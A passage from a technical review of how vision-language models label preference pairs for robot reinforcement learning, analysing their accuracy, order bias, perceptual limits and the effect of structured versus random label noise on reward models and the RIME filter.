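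Accuracy on the consistent pairs would be high. Ovis2 gave about 5,470 correct answers, 520 more than the 4,950 it would have given if every pair had been contradictory, with one correct answer each. That surplus is the number by which consistently right pairs outnumber consistently wrong ones. At most 639 pairs were consistent, so at least 90% of those must have been right. A paper could truthfully report 90% accuracy for a labeller that was right 54.7% of the time if it didn't mention that at least 87% of the pairs had been discarded.

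On Drawer Open, the same calculation gives the opposite result. At most 567 pairs would pass the check, and fewer than 40% of them would be labelled correctly. Ovis2's consistent answers on this task were usually wrong, so the check would have made its labels less accurate. The two tasks differ much more than their overall accuracies of 54.7% and 47.7% suggest.

### When the true reward is a poor standard

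Measured accuracy also depends on which reward the researchers treat as true. The simplest choice is task progress, such as how far a drawer is open. But progress is the same in every frame before the robot touches the drawer, so it can't be used to compare most of an untrained agent's behaviour. Benchmarks usually supply a shaped reward, which adds terms for intermediate steps such as bringing the gripper to the handle. This reward ranks nearly every pair, but the ranking depends on how its designer weighted the terms.

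The tests of Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL used a compromise in which the image with the object closer to its goal position wins, and the gripper's distance from the object matters only if the object is in the same place in both images. This rule can also be disputed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives the example of a robot that has moved an object further but lost its grip, compared with one that has made less progress but still holds the handle firmly. A judge could prefer either, depending on whether they care more about progress or control, but the scoring rule counts one of these answers as an error.

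Sweep Into is the clearest case where the true reward is a doubtful standard, because it includes a bonus for an unnecessary grasp. One image might show the gripper holding the cube some distance from the hole, and the other might show the cube closer to the hole with the gripper empty. The goal given to the labeller is to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole, so it should choose the second image. If the grasping bonus is large enough, the scripted teacher chooses the first, and the labeller's correct answer counts as an error.

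The labeller in RL-VLM-F could not have taken the grasp into account, because the robot arm was transparent. The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' analysis of accuracy by size of difference, which grouped the pairs by difference in task progress but scored the labels with the benchmark's shaped reward. If two images show a closed drawer, progress is equal, but the shaped reward is higher for the one with the gripper nearer the handle. A labeller that cannot see the gripper can only guess or answer "no preference". Some of the errors on the most similar pairs were therefore unavoidable, and the accuracy on those pairs understates how well the model judged what it was shown.

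Tu and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own label accuracy of around 70%. The scripted teacher picks a winner even when two segments have almost the same total reward, and they suggest that a person or a language model might not rank such pairs the same way. They also attribute some of the disagreement to the model's limits. The larger GPT-4o did agree with the teacher more often on Drawer Open, so the teacher's treatment of close pairs does not explain all of the disagreement. However, GPT-4o also declared more ties, so part of its advantage may have come from avoiding the closest pairs.

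On Button Press, Tu and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the benchmark's reward along two recordings. In one, an expert presses the button and holds still. In the other, the arm presses the button and then drifts away, so the button springs back. The reward that PEBBLE learned from the scripted teacher followed the benchmark's reward closely, as it should. The reward learned from the language model followed it less closely but produced a more successful policy. Tu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward may be a less effective guide than the goal itself, or that the imagined segments may have made reward learning more stable, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

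Distance to the goal can also mislead. In the maze tasks that Tu and colleagues used, the dense reward is based on the straight-line distance between the ball and its target. A ball just behind a wall from the target gets a high reward even though it may have a long way to travel. In a U-shaped maze, an agent trained directly on this reward scored 44, while one rewarded only for success scored 56. The difference is in the expected direction but not much larger than the variation between runs. A scripted teacher that used straight-line distance would mark a labeller wrong for preferring a ball that had a shorter route to the target but was farther away in a straight line.

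The Button Press task provides similar evidence. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* trained one set of agents on Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward, and another on a success-only reward with extra guidance from Ovis2's labels. The second set reached the best policy faster, although only 59.4% of the labels agreed with the distance rule. The guidance method explains part of this result, but a dense reward that trains agents more slowly than a success-only reward guided by such noisy labels is not a reliable standard for judging those labels.

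Some labels that disagree with the true reward may be defensible, but that doesn't show that most of them are. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL agreed with the true reward on 99.2% of CartPole pairs, where it is usually clear which pole is more upright. Its 29.6% error rate on Soccer includes plain mistakes. Li and colleagues give an example where one of their models described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. The true reward is most useful as a standard when the task has one obvious measure of success and the labeller can see everything the reward depends on.

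### People and newer models

An accuracy of 70% would be easier to interpret next to a person's score on the same pairs. A person comparing two nearly identical failures would also sometimes disagree with the scripted teacher, so 100% is probably not a realistic target. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person would answer at random, but they did not measure it. In PRIMT, Wang and colleagues collected expert labels on 200 pairs but treated them as the correct answers, so the results don't show how often the experts agreed with the true reward. Li and colleagues designed their noise models to imitate the mistakes of non-experts and left it to future user studies to measure how often people make them.

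The published figures are also old for this field. Every labeller in the table dates from 2024 or 2025, and most are small or cheap models that the researchers chose to keep costs down. Qwen2.5-VL's results suggest that a stronger model would make far fewer errors when the difference is plainly visible. It would also make fewer when it has to judge depth or find a partly hidden object, but still many. Katkuri and colleagues used a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but their success rates measure the trained policies rather than the labels. On Door Close and Button Press, those policies did much worse than the policies trained with the scripted teacher, which could reflect wrong labels, the transparent arm or the way the reward model learned from the labels. Running the scripted teacher on the same frames would help to separate these explanations and would require no further queries to the language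 model.

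## Why the labels are wrong

When a label disagrees with the scripted teacher, the labeller may have misjudged the evidence, or the evidence may not have been enough to determine the teacher's choice. A stronger model should misjudge less often, but it would still lack information about an object that the camera missed or a priority that the goal sentence left out. Even a perfect judge would therefore disagree with the teacher on some pairs.

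### Two failures to choose between

Early in training, most pairs of segments show two failed attempts. Tu and colleagues give an example from Button Press. In one segment, the gripper veers upwards in a large movement, and in the other it drifts back and to the left in a smaller one. Neither comes close to pressing the button. A person could compare the two for smoothness or for distance from the button, but the labeller has to say which does better at pressing it, and the lack of a clear answer is called query ambiguity.

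The scripted teacher avoids the problem because it instead compares the total true reward of each segment. If the totals are 14.31 and 14.29, it picks the segment with 14.31. The totals are decimal numbers and almost never equal, so the teacher nearly always picks a winner. It can rank failed attempts because it applies the weights that the benchmark's designer chose for closeness, grip and progress, not because it is a better judge of them. The labeller isn't given those weights.

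A pair is easiest to judge when exactly one segment succeeds. If a share $p$ of all segments succeed and the program draws pairs at random, this happens in $2p(1-p)$ of pairs. When 2% of segments succeed, about 4% of pairs contain one success and one failure. At a 50% success rate, half do, but at 90% the share falls to 18% because most pairs contain two successes. Pairs can therefore become harder to judge again late in training, although the replay buffer slows this by keeping old failures alongside new successes.

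The pair of Button Press segments described earlier shows that one comparison can be judged by different standards. The gripper in the first segment was closer to the button throughout, but GPT-4o-mini chose the second segment because its gripper was moving toward the button.

In the second segment, the gripper got closer to the button only by sinking. Its height above the button fell from 0.32 to 0.28, while its horizontal distance grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41. The button has to move towards higher y-values, so the gripper must push from the side where y is lower. In both segments it has overshot to the side where y is higher, but in the first it is coming back and in the second it is moving further past. The first segment is therefore better on both closeness to the button and progress towards a successful push, and the second is better only on the change in straight-line distance.

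Tu and colleagues do not report which segment the scripted teacher preferred, but a reward based mainly on closeness would have favoured the first segment at every step. A careful judge might also call GPT-4o-mini's answer a mistake rather than a reasonable reading of an ambiguous pair, so the two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart.

A stronger model can recognise that a question has no good answer. Tu and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's extra ties on Drawer Open as this kind of caution. They also added a worked example to the Button Press prompt to show the labeller how to answer, but label accuracy did not improve (72.3% without the example and 71.8% with it).

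### A preference for the second image

A labeller that cannot tell two segments apart but answers anyway may base its answer on something irrelevant. Some models base it on the order of the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* reports a severe case with Ovis2 on Meta-World. Ovis2 saw each pair in both orders, so without bias it would have chosen the second image about half the time. It chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task.

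On Button Press and Window Open, Ovis2 never answered "no preference", even the 200 times it was given the same image twice.

A toy model can separate this bias from the labeller's judgement. Suppose that Ovis2 answers "second" with probability $b$ whatever the images show. Otherwise it judges the content, and is right with probability $q$. Every pair appears in both orders, so its content-based answers split evenly between "first" and "second". On Window Open, 93.6% of all answers were "second", which gives

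$$b+\frac{1-b}{2}=0.936,\qquad b\approx 0.87$$

When Ovis2 ignores the content, it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is then

$$\frac{b}{2}+(1-b)\,q=0.5525,\qquad q\approx 0.91$$

The published accuracy of 54.7% counts the 100 self-comparisons as errors, and excluding them raises it to 55.25%. On this reading, Ovis2 ignored the images in 87% of the Window Open comparisons and was correct in about 90% of the rest.

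This is an independent calculation from the published counts, not a result from the paper. The same calculation gives very different results for the other tasks:

| Task | "Second" answers, of those naming a winner | Answers that ignore the content ($b$) | Accuracy of content-based answers ($q$) | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 94% | 87% | 91% | 54.7% |
| Button Press | 81% | 62% | 76% | 59.4% |
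| Door Open | 89% | 78% | 45% | 48.5% |
| Drawer Open | 94% | 89% | 30–34% | 47.7% |

The range for Drawer Open depends on how many of the self-comparisons Ovis2 labelled equal, which the published counts don't show. Removing the order bias would improve the labels a lot on Window Open and somewhat on Button Press. Without the bias, the labels would be no better than chance on Door Open and usually wrong on Drawer Open, so Ovis2 has some other problem with those two tasks.

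The toy model assumes that the bias is equally strong on every pair. Ovis2 might instead answer "second" unless the first image is obviously better. In that case, the answers it bases on the images come from the easiest pairs, and on the rest it would be right less than 91% of the time even without the bias. The published totals fit both explanations. Either way, they show that about 91% of the "first" answers on Window Open were right, compared with 52% of the "second" answers. The two answers should not carry equal weight in training, but they do under the usual loss.

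The model may tend to write "1" rather than prefer the second image. In the prompt, 0 means the first image is better and 1 means the second is, so either tendency would produce the same counts. Swapping the two codes while keeping the images in place would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

Order bias varies between models, and larger models do not always have less of it. The smaller Qwen3-VL showed a much weaker bias on the Franka Kitchen tasks. It chose the first image in 58% of its decided comparisons for the microwave and 57% for the burner, and the second image in 60% for the light switch. Since the direction of the bias changed with the task, the cause was probably not a fixed preference for one position.

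Better models should make fewer errors of this kind, because nothing in the images justifies them. The swapped-order check can also catch these errors in any model, though it requires a second query. But a labeller that must choose between two nearly identical images has only irrelevant cues to use, so some order effect may persist when the pair is ambiguous.

### What the camera misses

Li and colleagues attribute most of their labellers' errors to images that were too similar or that required more visual understanding than the model had. They illustrate the first problem with a pair of CartPole images in which one pole leans left and the other right at nearly the same angle. Their example of the second is the overlooked Soccer ball described earlier.

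The CartPole pair is difficult but, unlike the Button Press pair, not ambiguous. The only standard is how upright the pole is, which both images show. A labeller that could see the pole's angle more accurately would get it right, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model made almost no errors on this task.

Soccer is harder to classify. Li and colleagues note that the goal sometimes hides almost the whole ball, and that a person might miss it too. If a few of the ball's pixels are visible, a better model could find them. If the goal hides the ball completely, a model could still infer where it went from earlier frames, but a labeller that sees one image doesn't have them.

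Depth is a more general problem. A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, and a point at sideways distance $X$ and depth $Z$ lands at horizontal position

$$u=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. A gripper 10 centimetres to the side and 1 metre away appears in the same place as one 20 centimetres to the side and 2 metres away. The apparent size of a familiar object helps to tell them apart, but not precisely. A cube that looks 40 pixels wide from 1 metre looks 40.4 pixels wide from 99 centimetres. The scripted teacher reads exact positions from the simulator, so a one-centimetre difference is enough for it to pick a winner.

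*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gave its labellers images of each scene from one fixed camera position, and concedes that matching the true reward from such images may sometimes be impossible. It used the simulator's default views for every task. For Meta-World, it also removed the coloured markers that show the goal position and the ends of the gripper, in case they distracted the model. The labeller therefore had to infer how far a door or window should move.

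The paper suggests that Ovis2 may have done so badly on Door Open and Drawer Open because the objects are unlike anything in its training images. Meta-World's drawer is bright green, and its door is a solid black panel with an oddly shaped handle. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the toy model's result that Ovis2's content-based answers were no better than chance on these tasks. A model with broader training, or a more realistic simulator, should reduce such errors.

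Recent models still have trouble with fine spatial judgement. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, by having it control simulated robot arms directly. The model received three camera views and the robot's joint and gripper positions, but no depth measurements, and chose coordinates for the gripper to move to. Over 42 tasks, it succeeded in 22.5% of trials, more than any of the 40 purpose-trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. But on the tasks that test precision, it succeeded in only 4% of trials, while one purpose-trained policy reached 20%. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, never succeeded on those tasks.

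Astra sometimes lifted to the wrong height or approached at the wrong angle, even when it seemed to have understood the task. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether poor perception, poor physical knowledge or the control interface caused these errors. Steering a gripper is also harder than judging which of two grippers is closer, so a model that steers badly may still judge well. The errors are therefore indirect evidence that pairs differing by a centimetre or two will remain difficult for current models.

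### Progress against control

For some pairs, the labeller cannot determine which segment the teacher prefers, even when its input includes every relevant detail of both. For example, one segment may show more progress and the other a firmer grip.

Suppose one robot has opened a drawer by 12 centimetres and let go, while a second has opened it by 8 centimetres and is still holding on. A simple way to score them is

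$$\text{value}=\text{progress}+w\times\text{grip}$$

where grip is 1 if the robot holds the handle and 0 if it does not. The second robot wins if a firm grip is worth more than 4 centimetres of progress, and loses otherwise. The goal sentence, "to open the drawer", does not give a value for $w$. The reward-shaping study's scoring rule puts progress first, so it sides with the first robot. A teacher with a large bonus for grasping would side with the second.

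The better label for the same pair of images may also change as the agent trains. Losing the handle matters little if the robot can easily grip it again, but an agent early in training may have gripped it by luck and may not manage it again for thousands of steps. A labeller that receives only the images and the goal has no information about the agent's stage of training. The prompts for legged robots described earlier are meant to address this by having the model adapt its criteria to the current stage.

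When the instructions don't set the priorities, the labeller has to choose its own. Li and colleagues suggest that language models favour features that are easy to notice over those that matter for the task. They offer this as a reason to expect structured errors and do not test it separately. If they are right, the labeller's implicit $w$ would change with what stands out in each pair of images, which is worse than a fixed $w$ that differs from the teacher's.

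The person who writes the prompt can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the criteria, as Dong and colleagues did for the Darkroom grid world. In their prompt, a path that reaches the goal beats one that doesn't, and if both reach it, the one with more points wins. If neither does, the labeller should choose the path more likely to score well if the game continued, for instance the one that ends fewer squares from the goal. This last rule removes most of the ambiguity about which of two failures is better, which the goal sentences for robot arms leave unresolved.

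Such rules are easy to write for a grid, but for a robot arm somebody would have to decide how much a grip is worth, which is part of the reward design that preference labels are supposed to replace. A stronger model might choose a sensible priority more often, or decline to answer, but it has no way to get the user's intended priority unless the prompt includes it.

### Miscounting and misjudging distances

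In Darkroom, Qwen2.5 models ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, including one specialised in mathematics, also miscounted visits to the goal. The two scores in the earlier example differ by only three points, so a model that missed four of the better path's visits to the goal would reverse the label.

GPT-4.1 avoided the problem by running code, and Dong and colleagues conclude that access to such tools solves it. They are very likely right, since a program counts exactly, but the experiment did not test GPT-4.1 without code or a Qwen model with it. It therefore does not show how much the model and the code each contributed.

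Comparing coordinates takes more arithmetic than counting. To find which of two grippers is closer to a button, the labeller must subtract three pairs of numbers, square and add the differences, and repeat this for every step. In its faulty analysis of the Button Press pair, GPT-4o-mini restates the first and last positions but never calculates a distance.

This error is the easiest in this section to remove. A program could calculate the distances and add them to the prompt, or the labeller could run code, as GPT-4.1 did. The distances would show that one gripper is closer and the other is approaching, though the labeller would still have to decide which matters more. Code helps less with labels from images, because it needs positions, which the model must first estimate from the picture.

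### The wording of the goal

The labeller's answer can also depend on how the goal sentence is phrased. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of real robots. Its benchmark, RoboRMBench, contains 2,390 trajectories, each with a known level of progress, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per trajectory. Some paraphrases change the words and others the sentence structure. A third group, which the paper calls action-goal rewrites, presumably switches between naming an action, such as pushing a drawer, and naming its result, such as a closed drawer.

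Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't change its meaning, so the model should give the same recording the same score, but often it did not. Rewording the instruction could shift the progress score substantially, and in some cases changed the model's judgement from failure to success or the reverse. The problem was widespread among both commercial and open models, and it grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording.

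Larger models were not reliably more stable under paraphrase, and neither were models that reasoned in writing before answering. This is surprising because the question is unambiguous. The recording is fixed and people easily wrote the same goal in several ways, so paraphrase errors come from the labeller. Models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour were substantially more stable, which suggests that the right training matters more here than size.

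Jeung and colleagues tested progress scores, not preference labels. Comparisons may be less fragile, because any shift shared by both segments' scores cancels out. Suppose a model scores two segments 0.6 and 0.5. If a paraphrase lowers both scores by 0.3, the first segment is still preferred. If it lowers only the first score, to 0.3, the preference is reversed. The benchmark's headline results do not show how much of the shift is shared, so they cannot be converted into an error rate for labels.

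Tu and colleagues conclude from their worked-example test that a query's phrasing has little effect on label accuracy. This doesn't contradict RoboRMBench, because the test only added a sample answer and left the goal sentence unchanged. Two prompts can also be similarly accurate and still give different labels. The original prompt was right on 72.3% of pairs and the new one on 71.8%. If they were wrong on entirely different pairs, their labels would differ on 56% of them (27.7% + 28.2%).

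Most training runs use one goal sentence throughout, so any effect of its wording would push thousands of labels in the same direction, and asking the same question repeatedly would not reveal it. In the NetHack experiments described earlier, after a slight rewording of the prompt used to collect preference labels, the agent went down the dungeon instead of exploiting a hallucination on the first level.

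Some goal sentences are incomplete or wrong. For the Franka Kitchen tests, the reward-shaping study changed two of the benchmark's task descriptions. It added that the light switch is on the panel above the stove, where a reader would not expect it, and corrected the burner task to name the top left burner. A labeller that followed the old burner description exactly could have watched the wrong burner. A stronger model might infer where the switch is, but it would have no reason to doubt the old burner description.

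### How much a stronger model could fix

Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL in three sizes are the clearest evidence of how much of the error a stronger model could remove. The largest model's error rate was 98% lower than the smallest's on CartPole, but only 36% lower on Soccer.

The largest model's error rates also limit how many errors could have been unavoidable. Let $u$ be the share of pairs on which the labeller's input does not determine the teacher's answer, so that even a perfect judge has to guess. A guess is wrong half the time, so the error rate is at least $u/2$. The largest model's error rate on CartPole was 0.8%, so at most about 1.6% of the pairs were undecidable, and a perfect judge with the same input could have avoided nearly all of the smallest model's errors there.

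On Soccer, the largest model was wrong on 29.6% of pairs, so the same limit is 59%. That is too high to show whether the remaining errors come mostly from hidden balls and lost depth or mostly from the model failing to detect what is in the image.

Two further tests on the same Soccer pairs would help to split the 29.6% by cause. If the model corrects an answer after seeing a second camera view, the original image probably lacked something the model needed. If a stronger model gets the answer right from the original image alone, the information was there and the weaker model missed it. Li and colleagues used a single view and no model stronger than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, so their results do not separate the two causes.

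## What wrong labels do to the reward and the policy

The training loss treats every label as correct, so labelling errors carry over into the reward model. Which pairs are mislabelled matters more than how many. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors concentrated on one kind of pair can cause the reward model to learn the wrong preference.

### Random flips weaken the signal

Under uniform noise, every answer has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. If an error-free labeller would prefer the first segment with probability $p$, the recorded labels prefer it with probability

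$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With $e=0.3$ and $p=0.9$, this is $0.3+0.4\times0.9=0.66$. Out of 100 labels on such pairs, about 66 favour the better segment instead of 90. Subtracting one half from each side shows what has changed:

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

As long as $e$ is below 0.5, most labels still favour the better segment. But the amount by which their share exceeds 0.5 is multiplied by $1-2e$, and here it falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

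A weaker signal takes more labels to detect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a method for training language models that uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. They proved that with $n$ labels and $d$ parameters, the error of the trained policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

$n$ must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$ to keep this limit constant. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a known flip rate. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, found the same scaling in a lower bound for classification, so no learning method can avoid this increase in the worst case.

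| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

If GPT-4o-mini were equally likely to mislabel any pair on Button Press, training at its 72.3% accuracy would require about five times as many labels as training with error-free labels. At the 58.2% accuracy it has without any checks, training would require about 37 times as many.

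Noise also compresses the learned reward. When 30% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference for one segment over another appears as a 66% preference, and the fitted gap between their reward totals falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Even the most obvious choice yields only 70% agreement, so no directly fitted gap can exceed 0.85. Large gaps therefore shrink more than small ones, which can distort how the agent weighs one big improvement against several minor ones.

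With 10,000 labels on Button Press, the noise-filtering method in *RIME* succeeded in 99.9% of trials when 10% of labels were wrong, 92.2% when 20% were wrong and 38.8% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of labels raised the last figure to 80.0%. In the paper's main comparisons, the noisier runs received two to four times as many labels, so those results understate how much noise reduces success.

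*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* also flipped labels at random, on Door Open, but used the learned reward only as extra guidance alongside a success reward. Learning became faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, they steered the agent away from the goal early in training.

Order bias can act much like uniform noise. If the program shows pairs in random order, a labeller that always answers "second" favours each segment equally often. According to the shaping paper, these contradictory labels bring the learned values of the two images closer together. This obscures the true order without reversing it, which may be why Ovis2's labels on Window Open were still useful at 55% accuracy.

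### When the error rate depends on the pair

Li and colleagues model feature-dependent noise by replacing the constant $e$ with a flip rate $N(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)$ that varies by pair:

$$\tilde p(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)=N+(1-2N)\,p$$

If $N=0.7$ and $p=0.9$, the result is 0.34, so most labels on the pair favour the worse segment. A reward model that fits them will learn the reversed order, and more labels of the same kind will make it more confident in that order.

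Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this for classification. Where noise makes a wrong answer the most likely label, no method that uses only the noisy labels is guaranteed to recover the right answer. Elsewhere, more data reduces the error.

Three hypothetical labellers with the same 70% accuracy can therefore teach very different things:

| Where the labeller errs | What unlimited labels show about each pair |
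|---|---|
| 30% of the time on every pair | The right order on all pairs |
| Half the time on 60% of pairs, never on the rest | The right order on 40%, nothing about the rest |
| 75% of the time on 40% of pairs, never on the rest | The right order on 60%, the reverse on the rest |

Structured errors can be less harmful than this. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) identifies a broad range of noise that depends on the features of the examples but leaves their ranking unchanged. In one set of human labels for photographs, 40% were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4% of the images. Those labels had ten categories, though, so mistakes could spread over nine wrong answers, whereas every mistake in a choice between two segments supports the same wrong answer.

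### How RIME filters labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE that looks for labels the reward model finds surprising. The measure is the label's loss, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. At each update, the program does one of three things with a label:

- It keeps the label if the loss is below a lower threshold.
- It reverses the label if the loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded answer less than a 0.1% chance.
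- It leaves the label out of the update if the loss falls between the two thresholds.

The lower threshold rests on an assumption that the model already fits correct labels well. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. Then a wrong label must have a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho=0.1$, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.1, which means the model gives each one a probability of at least 90%. Wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. RIME estimates $\rho$ from the labels it trusted in the last update. It also raises the threshold by an allowance that shrinks during training, because correct labels can have a high loss when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

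A filter based on the reward model's predictions needs sensible predictions from the start. RIME therefore trains the model during exploration to reproduce the exploration reward, instead of starting it with random values.

RIME worked well against uniform noise on most tasks. With 30% of labels wrong, it succeeded in 80% of Button Press trials, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, and in 59% of Hammer trials, compared with 9%. On Cheetah, however, both methods averaged about 600 out of 1,000 across the five error rates tested.

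*RIME* also tested labels from five students who knew nothing about robotics. They labelled 100 pairs to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. The robot still learned consecutive backflips with RIME, and did much better than with PEBBLE. The students' error rate is in the same range as those of the weaker language-model labellers, although the tasks differ.

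The filter works poorly on close pairs. If the reward model gives the right answer a 55% chance, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one has a loss of 0.80, too small a difference to separate them. The filter can also fail when the labeller's errors are consistent. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so randomly flipped labels have a high loss early in training. But if the labeller always makes the same mistake, the mistake is itself a pattern. Once the reward model has learned it, the wrong labels have a low loss and the correct ones have a high loss, so the filter may remove the correct ones.

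### Experiments with structured noise

To test this, Li and colleagues started with correct labels from a scripted teacher and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them. Besides uniform noise, they tried several rules for choosing the pairs:

- **Similarity noise** affects pairs whose segments are alike. The "distance" version compares their states and actions directly, and the "VAE" version compares short summaries made by a neural network.
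- **Magnitude noise** affects pairs that differ greatly in one physical feature, such as the torque at the joints or the movement of the gripper.
- **Margin noise** affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals, so the affected pairs change as the model learns.
- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with one of the other rules.

RIME was run five times for each combination of noise and task. The tasks were three from DMControl and three from Meta-World (Hammer, Sweep Into and Button Press). The table gives the average final returns on DMControl, where a perfect score is 1,000.

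| Noise | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 | 575 | 102 |
| Similarity (distance) | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 | 443 | 89 |
| Similarity (VAE) | 601 | 212 | 884 | 94 | 402 | 130 |
| Magnitude | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 | 568 | 107 |
| Margin | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 | 460 | 120 |
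| Distance hybrid | 562 | 0.04 | 762 | 170 | 326 | 91 |
| VAE hybrid | 569 | 251 | 829 | 84 | 523 | 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 522 | 79 | 728 | 90 | 478 | 58 |

The largest contrast is on HalfCheetah. At 40% noise, the agent earned a return of 309 under uniform noise and 0.04 under distance-hybrid noise, so it learned nothing in the second case. On Walker, several kinds of structured noise reduced returns less than uniform noise did. At 40% noise, the agent earned 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform noise. At 30%, it earned 625 under magnitude noise and 363 under uniform noise.

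Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude noise can be easy to filter because the wrong labels share an obvious feature, such as large torques. The Meta-World results mostly fit this explanation. On Button Press at 30% noise, the return was 3,477 with magnitude noise, 2,782 with uniform noise and 865 with margin noise.

They also designed an adversarial noise to get past RIME's filter, by reversing the labels for which the reward model gave the wrong answer the highest probability. This usually did more damage than uniform noise, but on Walker it did less at every noise level.

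Structured noise gave a lower average return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons on DMControl, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. At 40% noise on Walker, for example, the standard deviation was 104 for uniform noise and 166 for distance noise. Li and colleagues also tried several mixes of the two rules in magnitude-hybrid noise and chose one for each task and noise level. Uniform noise had no such setting, so the comparison probably makes the hybrid look more harmful than it would with a single fixed mix.

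Comparing RIME with methods that have no filter helps to explain the HalfCheetah collapse. RUNE, like PEBBLE, trains on the labels as they come, but it also rewards exploration where the reward is uncertain. At 40% noise on HalfCheetah, the returns were:

| Noise | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 |
| Similarity (distance) | 270 | 231 | 206 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 |
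| Distance hybrid | 0.04 | 280 | 240 |

PEBBLE scored 280 under margin noise, where RIME scored zero, so the wrong labels alone cannot have caused RIME's collapse. RIME probably made the collapse much worse by keeping wrong labels or removing correct ones. The comparison isn't exact, because margin noise depends on each method's reward model and so affects different pairs.

This gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' theoretical finding that ignoring label noise is nearly optimal in the worst case. However, their proof covers classification from a fixed dataset, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often overfit noisy labels. RIME's filter still helped on other tasks. On Button Press with 20% distance-hybrid noise, RIME scored 3,053, compared with 1,282 for PEBBLE.

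### Do language-model errors behave like structured noise?

In the Qwen2.5-VL tests described earlier, Li and colleagues also compared each model's labels to labels with uniform noise at the same error rate. On CartPole, a return closer to zero is better.

| Task and labeller | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with equal uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
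| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled almost half of the CartPole pairs, yet its labels trained a fairly good policy. Random errors at the same rate led to complete failure. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making most of its mistakes on similar images, so the reward could still distinguish an upright pole from a falling one. The failure with random errors is unsurprising, since about 140 times as many labels are needed at that error rate, according to the formula above.

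The CartPole results for the two larger models show the opposite, with better returns under uniform noise. But each result comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence against the explanation. Chance clearly affects the Soccer results too. Under uniform noise, the run with 35.6% errors earned 362 and the run with 29.6% errors earned only 3, although fewer errors should not make learning harder. No Soccer run solved the task, so those results are little help in judging which kind of error is worse.

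The test shows that an overall error rate can be a poor guide to how useful a model's labels are. Together with Wang and colleagues' finding that RL-VLM-F erred more often on similar images, it is also good evidence that these errors are not uniform. It does not show that language-model errors are generally less harmful than random ones, or that similarity alone explains the CartPole result. A better control would give the scripted teacher the same error rate as the language model at each level of similarity. If the policies then performed alike over many runs, similarity would be enough to explain the effect.

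### How a reward model averages out errors

A reward model can rank a pair correctly even if every label on that pair is wrong, because it gives each state one score that is fitted to all the comparisons involving that state.

Take five drawer positions, from A (fully open) to E (closed), and label each of the ten possible pairs equally often. Suppose the labeller always gets neighbouring positions wrong and always gets the others right. Four of the ten pairs then have wrong labels. In this balanced case, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the positions by how many comparisons each one wins:

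| Position | Wins if neighbours are reversed | Wins if the most distant pairs are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 |

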